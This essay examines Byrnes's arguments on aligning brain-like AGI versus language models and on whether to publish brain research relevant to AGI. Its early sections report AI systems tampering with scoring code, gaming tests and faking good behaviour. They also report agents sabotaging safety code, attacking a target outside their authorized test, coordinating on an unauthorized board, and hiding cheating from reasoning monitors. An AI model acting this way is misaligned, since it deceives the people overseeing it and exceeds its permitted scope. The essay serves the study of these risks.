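Developers have used much more reinforcement learning since late 2024, and the new models have cheated in ways that fit Byrnes's expectation. In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had tampered with its scoring in about 30% of runs on a set of research tasks where it could see the scoring code, and in under 1% of runs on a broader set of tasks. In one case, it was supposed to make a program faster and instead altered the timer. METR asked o3 ten times whether the user wanted such behavior, and its answer was no every time.

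Anthropic showed in November 2025 that a model that learns to cheat can start misbehaving in other ways. Its researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where those methods worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to fake good behavior, and it sabotaged code meant for safety research in 12% of tests. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable removed 75–90% of this wider misbehavior, though the model still cheated. The model had apparently learned from human text to associate cheating with other bad behavior. Learning from human text therefore made the problem worse, but it also made the remedy possible. The same remedy wouldn't work on a brain-like AGI that had no such associations.

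In the most serious incident, on 11–13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. In September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope.

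These agents pursued a score and ignored the limits that people had set, much as Byrnes expects of systems shaped by reward. The incident is weaker evidence that they had turned against people in general, because they were taking a test that asked them to break into computers and went wrong by attacking a target outside the test. It also doesn't show how much of the behavior came from reinforcement learning, since nobody has published a comparison with the same model before that training.

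Other results suggest that developers can reduce the damage. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting, and its rate of covert misbehavior in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. Some of the improvement may have come from the model detecting that it was being tested. Shapira told Byrnes that using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had made him less sure that useful agents would be hard to control, because it did long tasks well and then waited for the next instruction. Byrnes answered that companies seem to have learned how to limit the harm from a "little sprinkling" of reinforcement learning. He describes the process as making models more competent but somewhat less honest, and says he doesn't know whether companies can ever eliminate the loss of honesty.

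### Drift

A language model with fixed parameters doesn't change while it is in use. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many methods for evaluating and aligning AI depend on this stability, and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* warns that it may soon end. Brain-like AGI would never have this stability, so it could have good intentions at first and lose them later.

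Byrnes thinks a language model that learned without limit would have the same problem. "I think you can choose alignment or capabilities, but not both," he told Shapira. To stop its mistakes from accumulating, the model would have to keep the ideas that get results, and he expects those ideas to gradually replace the decent habits it learned by imitation. For example, if each day's learning replaced 1% of what remained from imitation, 37% would be left after 100 days and less than 1% after 500.

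One reader of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* suggested that if imitation gives a model something like human social instincts, those instincts could guide what it learns next, as they do in people. Byrnes replied that a language model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but can't imitate the way the person changes during that month. Even if this means the model couldn't learn as people do, a model that learned some other way might still keep its scruples. The 1% in the example above would apply to those scruples only if new lessons replaced old habits evenly, and people can study for years without becoming less kind.

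*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes more specific ways a learning model could go wrong. Customers, rather than developers, would choose the tasks a model learns from at work. A model rewarded for sales could become more manipulative, just as people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time. One research team has already trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while hiding signs that the student used AI. A model could also reason its way from a mixture of ordinary values to one simple principle, as some philosophers do, and act on what that principle implies. If many copies shared a memory, one copy's new values could spread to the others.

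Tests before release would then reveal less, because nobody can easily reproduce months of experience in advance. Developers could limit how far a model may change, store what it learns as readable text, or repeat its character training every day. They could do less of this with a brain-like AGI. According to Byrnes, it has to learn by changing its parameters. It also has no original character to restore unless someone has already written a good reward function.

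### Weaker supervisors and written thoughts

Many researchers hope to use a trusted, weaker AI to check a stronger one, then use the stronger one to check the next. Byrnes sees three obstacles to doing this with brain-like AGI. First, nobody knows how to make even a weak one trustworthy, so the process can't start. Second, a supervisor would have to learn the stronger system's new ideas to judge them, and those ideas could change the supervisor's own goals. Third, spot checks work badly on a system that has been learning for months. If an AGI has spent half a year planning a company, a supervisor can't tell whether one of its decisions is sensible without learning nearly everything the AGI has learned.

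Language models could serve as the first link, since Byrnes considers them basically trustworthy, and they may now be able to help more than he expected. In April 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model using only a weak model's answers. Scores ran from 0, if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, to 1, if it did as well as it would have after learning from correct answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 and the agents reached 0.97. The method then made no significant difference to one of Anthropic's own larger models, and some agents tried to game the score. The agents did help with alignment research, but on a problem where a computer could measure success, and nobody has a comparable measure of whether an AGI cares about people.

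Supervisors of language models also benefit from reading much of the models' reasoning. In March 2025, OpenAI described a model that wrote "Let's hack" before cheating on a programming task. A weaker model that read such reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% when it saw only the actions. When the researchers penalized the model for writing such thoughts, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. This advantage is therefore easy to lose, and written reasoning can also leave things out. Supervisors of brain-like AGI might not have the advantage to begin with, because most human planning is never put into sentences.

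### What brain-like AGI has in its favor

The developers of a brain-like AGI could choose its innate drives directly by writing a reward function, which is code that people can inspect and debate before anyone runs it. A language model's developers start with whatever habits, good and bad, the model picks up from trillions of words of human writing, and then try to bring out the good ones. They can describe the character they want in plain English, but they don't control exactly how training turns that description into behavior.

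Byrnes can also point out that humans often stay kind through a lifetime of learning, which no language model has yet done.

Neither advantage helps until someone finds the right code for the reward function. Developers of language models can already test thousands of situations, see what went wrong and try again, while researchers on brain-like AGI have no safe reward function and no system to test one on. Given current knowledge, brain-like AGI would be harder to align. A good theory of social drives could reverse this for very capable systems, because it would address continual learning directly, while methods that preserve a language model's original habits might not last as long.

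### Are the two kinds converging?

Language models are becoming more like brain-like AGI in the respects that worry Byrnes. Companies are training them with more reinforcement learning and want them to learn on the job. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that continual learning may be less difficult than it seems, and an Anthropic researcher, Sholto Douglas, as predicting a satisfying solution in 2026. Byrnes doubts it. He also expects such learning to gradually erode a model's decency, so he doesn't think building AGI from language models would avoid the problem.

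Greenblatt, who expects developers to build language models into any new system, is more hopeful. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 2*, he accepted that brain-like AGI and language models could differ a lot in how hard they are to align, but thought that training on human feedback, tools for reading a network and methods for containing an untrusted AI would carry over. The tools and containment methods probably would, at least in part. Training on human feedback is more doubtful, because it works by favoring habits the model already has.

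How much of the language model's decency a combined system kept would depend on which part made the decisions. If the language model proposed plans and could refuse bad ones, its habits would still influence what the system did. If it only supplied knowledge, and a critic trained by reward chose among the plans, the system could predict exactly what a decent person would do without that affecting the choice.

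## Whether brain research relevant to AGI should be published

Researchers might find a safe reward function for brain-like AGI, but they would have to find it before someone works out how the cortex learns. A neuroscientist who discovered that would normally publish it. If Byrnes is right that little else separates today's toy models from general AI, the paper could let thousands of groups build AGI that nobody knows how to control.

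In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes writes that progress towards AGI depends on researchers who play with toy models and post their papers and code online. He calls regulating this "a hell of an ask", and thinks it is so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time. That leaves researchers and their funders to decide whether to publish.

### Dangerous ideas and the neuroscience overhang

In his 2011 paper *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. A *data hazard* comes from details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea that is dangerous even without the details, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. An *attention hazard* comes from pointing out the importance of information that is already public.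 Bostrom listed ways that information can do harm, but didn't try to weigh them against the benefits of sharing it.

A correct theory of how the cortex learns would be an idea hazard, and Byrnes thinks existing research would make the hazard worse. By his count, about 100,000 papers describe in detail how the brain works. Engineers can't do much with them yet because they don't know which details matter. Once they understood how the cortex learns, they could quickly pick out the brain's useful tricks and add them to an AI. Byrnes calls this store of unused findings the "neuroscience overhang".

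If the first working program learned well but kept forgetting old lessons, its makers could look up how the hippocampus replays past experience and copy that, which might save them years of inventing their own solution. A language model could help a small team search the papers. The overhang of published research may be less complete than Byrnes supposes, since the papers cover much less about how each area of the cortex learns. But nobody can withdraw what is already in print, so holding back one more detail would do little good, while holding back the main idea would matter much more.

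### Which half to study first

Byrnes's rule of thumb is to work out the steering subsystem before the learning subsystem, preferably long before. If the learning subsystem came first, people would be experimenting with powerful learning algorithms without knowing how to make them compassionate, even if they wanted to.

He thinks neuroscientists are studying the brain in the wrong order. In 2023 he wrote that almost all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, and look at the hypothalamus and brainstem only where they connect directly to those regions. This is partly because it is easy to study how rats learn from reward without asking why they like some things and dislike others. An experimenter needs only one thing that rats like and one that they dislike, such as cheese and electric shocks.

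The rule concerns the order of two discoveries, which a simple subtraction can express:

margin = year someone works out the learning algorithm − year someone works out the social drives

Suppose these discoveries would otherwise come in 2040 and 2043, a margin of −3 years. A new research tool brings the first forward by one year and the second by five. The margin becomes 2039 − 2038 = 1 year, so the drives now come first. This invented example shows how a tool that speeds up both kinds of research could still be worth having. It would also leave everyone a year less to prepare, which Byrnes counts as a real drawback.

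The rule is easiest to apply to a detailed map of the hypothalamus. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of circuits with specific jobs, and Byrnes says researchers have mostly measured the ones with an obvious medical use, such as the hunger circuits relevant to obesity. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne argue that existing brain maps leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and sociality. In Asterisk, Marblestone suggests comparing these circuits in related species with different social instincts. Such work could help engineers write a reward function while revealing little about how the cortex learns.

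Even so, some knowledge of the steering subsystem could make AI more capable. Marblestone's essay mentions inborn rewards for play and exploration that help animals learn useful skills. A developer with no interest in safety could copy those rewards. The rule would therefore be better if it favored research on compassion and the wish for approval over research on curiosity, even though both kinds of drive belong to the steering subsystem.

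A theory of what the cortex's six layers do is the clearest example of something to hold back. But most existing theories must be wrong, since they contradict one another, and publishing a wrong theory does little harm. A theory's author usually can't tell whether it is right until someone turns it into a working program. The time to consider whether to publish would be then, before posting the code. If Byrnes is right that brain-like AI will look unimpressive until shortly before it becomes dangerous, even that might be too late.

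### Whole-brain wiring maps

A connectome is a map of an animal's neurons and their connections. It covers both of Byrnes's subsystems, so the rule doesn't settle whether to make one. In 2023 he argued that better mapping technology would be good for AI safety. A map of an adult cortex mostly shows what that cortex has learned rather than how it learns, much as the numbers in a trained network don't include the code that trained it. In the hypothalamus and brainstem, the wiring is mostly inborn, so a map would show the design. Byrnes has read hundreds of papers that trace where neurons send their fibers, and said he would happily give up 20 brain-scanning papers for one of them.

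A human connectome might also help with whole brain emulation. A copy of a kind person would presumably be kind, so Byrnes would like emulation to come before other forms of AGI. He thinks this is unlikely, because anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could already build brain-like AGI. If a complete human connectome had been made in advance, emulation and brain-like AGI might arrive at nearly the same time.

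*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* gives Byrnes's argument about connectomes only a little weight. It argues that emulation research does harm until it succeeds completely, because researchers partway there would have working pieces of a brain that AI developers could use. A team that could copy a whole brain could also copy a small piece of cortex. If the team used machine learning to fill the gaps in its data, the result would become more capable without becoming much more human. The essay says ordinary neuroscience is unlikely to produce such pieces any time soon, so its argument applies mainly to projects that aim at emulation.

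Flourish's plan to look for the brain's core algorithm in the wiring of cortical columns challenges Byrnes more directly. He could answer that researchers have already mapped a cubic millimeter of mouse cortex without finding the algorithm. But his comparison with a trained network works best for a map of one adult brain. Comparing brain maps of trained and untrained animals could show which connections change with learning, which would be evidence about the learning rule. *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo*, a Portuguese-language news article, describes a recent study that mapped part of an elephantfish's hindbrain and combined the map with functional data to investigate learning.

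Comparisons like these may soon become easier. *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the 21 million images behind a complete map of the fruit fly brain, now wants to make smaller, comparative maps for researchers who lack the equipment. They could ask him to compare the hypothalamus in two species or the cortex before and after learning. Byrnes's argument for connectomes is therefore strongest when funders choose to map deep brain structures.

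### How far the mapping has got

The largest finished map by number of neurons is of a male fruit fly. Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* describes it as a seamless map of the brain and nerve cord. IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* counts over 166,000 neurons of 11,691 types, and says the work appeared in *Cell* on 3 September 2026 after about ten years of collaboration. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, roughly 420 times as many as the fly, and a human has about 86 billion, roughly 520,000 times as many.

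Researchers have mapped only small pieces of mammal brains at this level of detail. In 2024, a team from Harvard and Google published a map of about a cubic millimeter of human cortex, which is less than a millionth of a human brain. The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* reports that researchers intend to apply the fly project's techniques to mice eventually, and hope mapping will become faster and cheaper, as genome sequencing did. The Portuguese article says that a human map is far beyond current techniques and that a whole-brain map of the larval zebrafish is under way.

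In 2023 Byrnes thought it wasn't crazy to hope for a wiring map of a whole primate brain in the 2020s and a human one in the 2030s. A software engineer on Princeton's fly project replied that even a mouse brain within about ten years was somewhat optimistic, because people still had to correct the computer's tracing by hand. The engineer's estimate looks better so far. If brain-like AGI arrived near the early end of Byrnes's range for it, a human wiring map would probably come too late to help.

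A finished map would still leave a lot of work to do. It wouldn't show everything about the chemical signals that neurons release and respond to, which matter a great deal in the hypothalamus. Byrnes also worries that human social drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees, so a mouse map might not show how the human drives work.

### The case for publishing

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes concedes that secrecy would hurt safety research. If the method stayed secret, most researchers couldn't work on making it safe, and nobody could assess its risks publicly. Researchers might design a good reward function and have no way to test it with the real learning algorithm. But if the method became public, he expects superintelligence to follow so quickly that the extra help would come too late. He doesn't think a ban on closed AI development would solve this either, because it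 would speed up development further and nobody could enforce it on a small group with a few chips.

Voluntary secrecy has another weakness, which Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the "unilateralist's curse" in 2016. When many people can each release something, the decision effectively belongs to whoever is most optimistic about it. If 100 laboratories made the same discovery, and each independently had a 2% chance of deciding to publish, the chance that at least one would do so is:

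1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Laboratories could do better by consulting one another, but physicists found this difficult even in 1939. Leo Szilard asked his colleagues to keep secret any experiments relevant to a nuclear chain reaction, but a French team published its results anyway. American physicists later withheld their papers. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that they had stopped publishing on the subject and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb.

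Secrecy could also harm patients. Marblestone thinks addiction, obsessive-compulsive disorder and depression may result from faults in the circuits that evaluate what a person does. Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect AI to help find subtle "fingerprints" of neurological and psychiatric disease in wiring maps. Byrnes's rule would allow much of this research, but epilepsy, strokes and dementia often involve the cortex. Giving up the study of the cortex would seriously harm patients in return for an uncertain delay. Holding back a working learning algorithm would harm them far less, because doctors can treat most of these conditions without a program that learns like the cortex.

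People who expect language models to reach general AI first make the simpler objection that the delay would achieve nothing. Byrnes partly agreed in 2023, writing that if language models could become powerful enough to transform the world, he expected this to happen so soon that no other research program would matter. This is a good reason not to restrict neuroscience broadly, but a weaker reason to publish the one algorithm that Byrnes fears, since withholding it would do little harm if language models did come first.

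### What researchers and funders do

Public funders encourage openness. The US National Institutes of Health has required grant applicants since 2023 to plan how they will share their data. Since July 2025, it has also required newly accepted papers from its grants to be free to read as soon as they are published. The male fly map's license lets anyone reuse it, and outsiders can quickly put such open data to new uses. IlSoftware.it reports that within days an outside developer had connected a simulation of the whole network to the video game *DOOM*, using two of the fly's dopamine neurons to signal damage in the hope that the network would learn. The developer had decided which cells controlled which commands, so the experiment wasn't a digital fly playing a game.

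Private funders haven't adopted Byrnes's rule either. Astera supports his work on social drives, but it also funds Dileep George's AGI project, and George plans to share his findings publicly. Flourish may keep its algorithm private for commercial reasons, which could slow the algorithm's spread but would also keep it from outside safety researchers.

Withholding results has proved hard even in biology, where the dangers are easier to see. In 2011 a US advisory board asked two journals to leave out the methods from papers on making bird flu spread between ferrets. The board reversed its advice a few months later, and both papers appeared in full in 2012. Neuroscience has no comparable review for research on how the brain learns.

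### When the two halves can't be separated

Byrnes's rule is hard to apply to his own theory of compassion, which depends on thought assessors, part of the learning subsystem. To test the theory, researchers would have to find out what makes an assessor start or stop learning. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that AI safety has a similar problem, because researchers can't understand AGI well enough to align it without also learning things that would help others build it.

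Researchers can still choose how much to publish of a result that could advance both safety and capabilities. Byrnes's 2024 sketch, for example, proposes that an assessor stops learning at certain moments, without explaining how the cortex builds a world model. A study of how the cortex forms the concept of another person would be harder to publish in part, because the same finding could help an engineer make an AI care about people or just make it more intelligent. The scientists could first show such a result to a few safety researchers, which would take little time and might reveal whether the dangerous part needed to be published.
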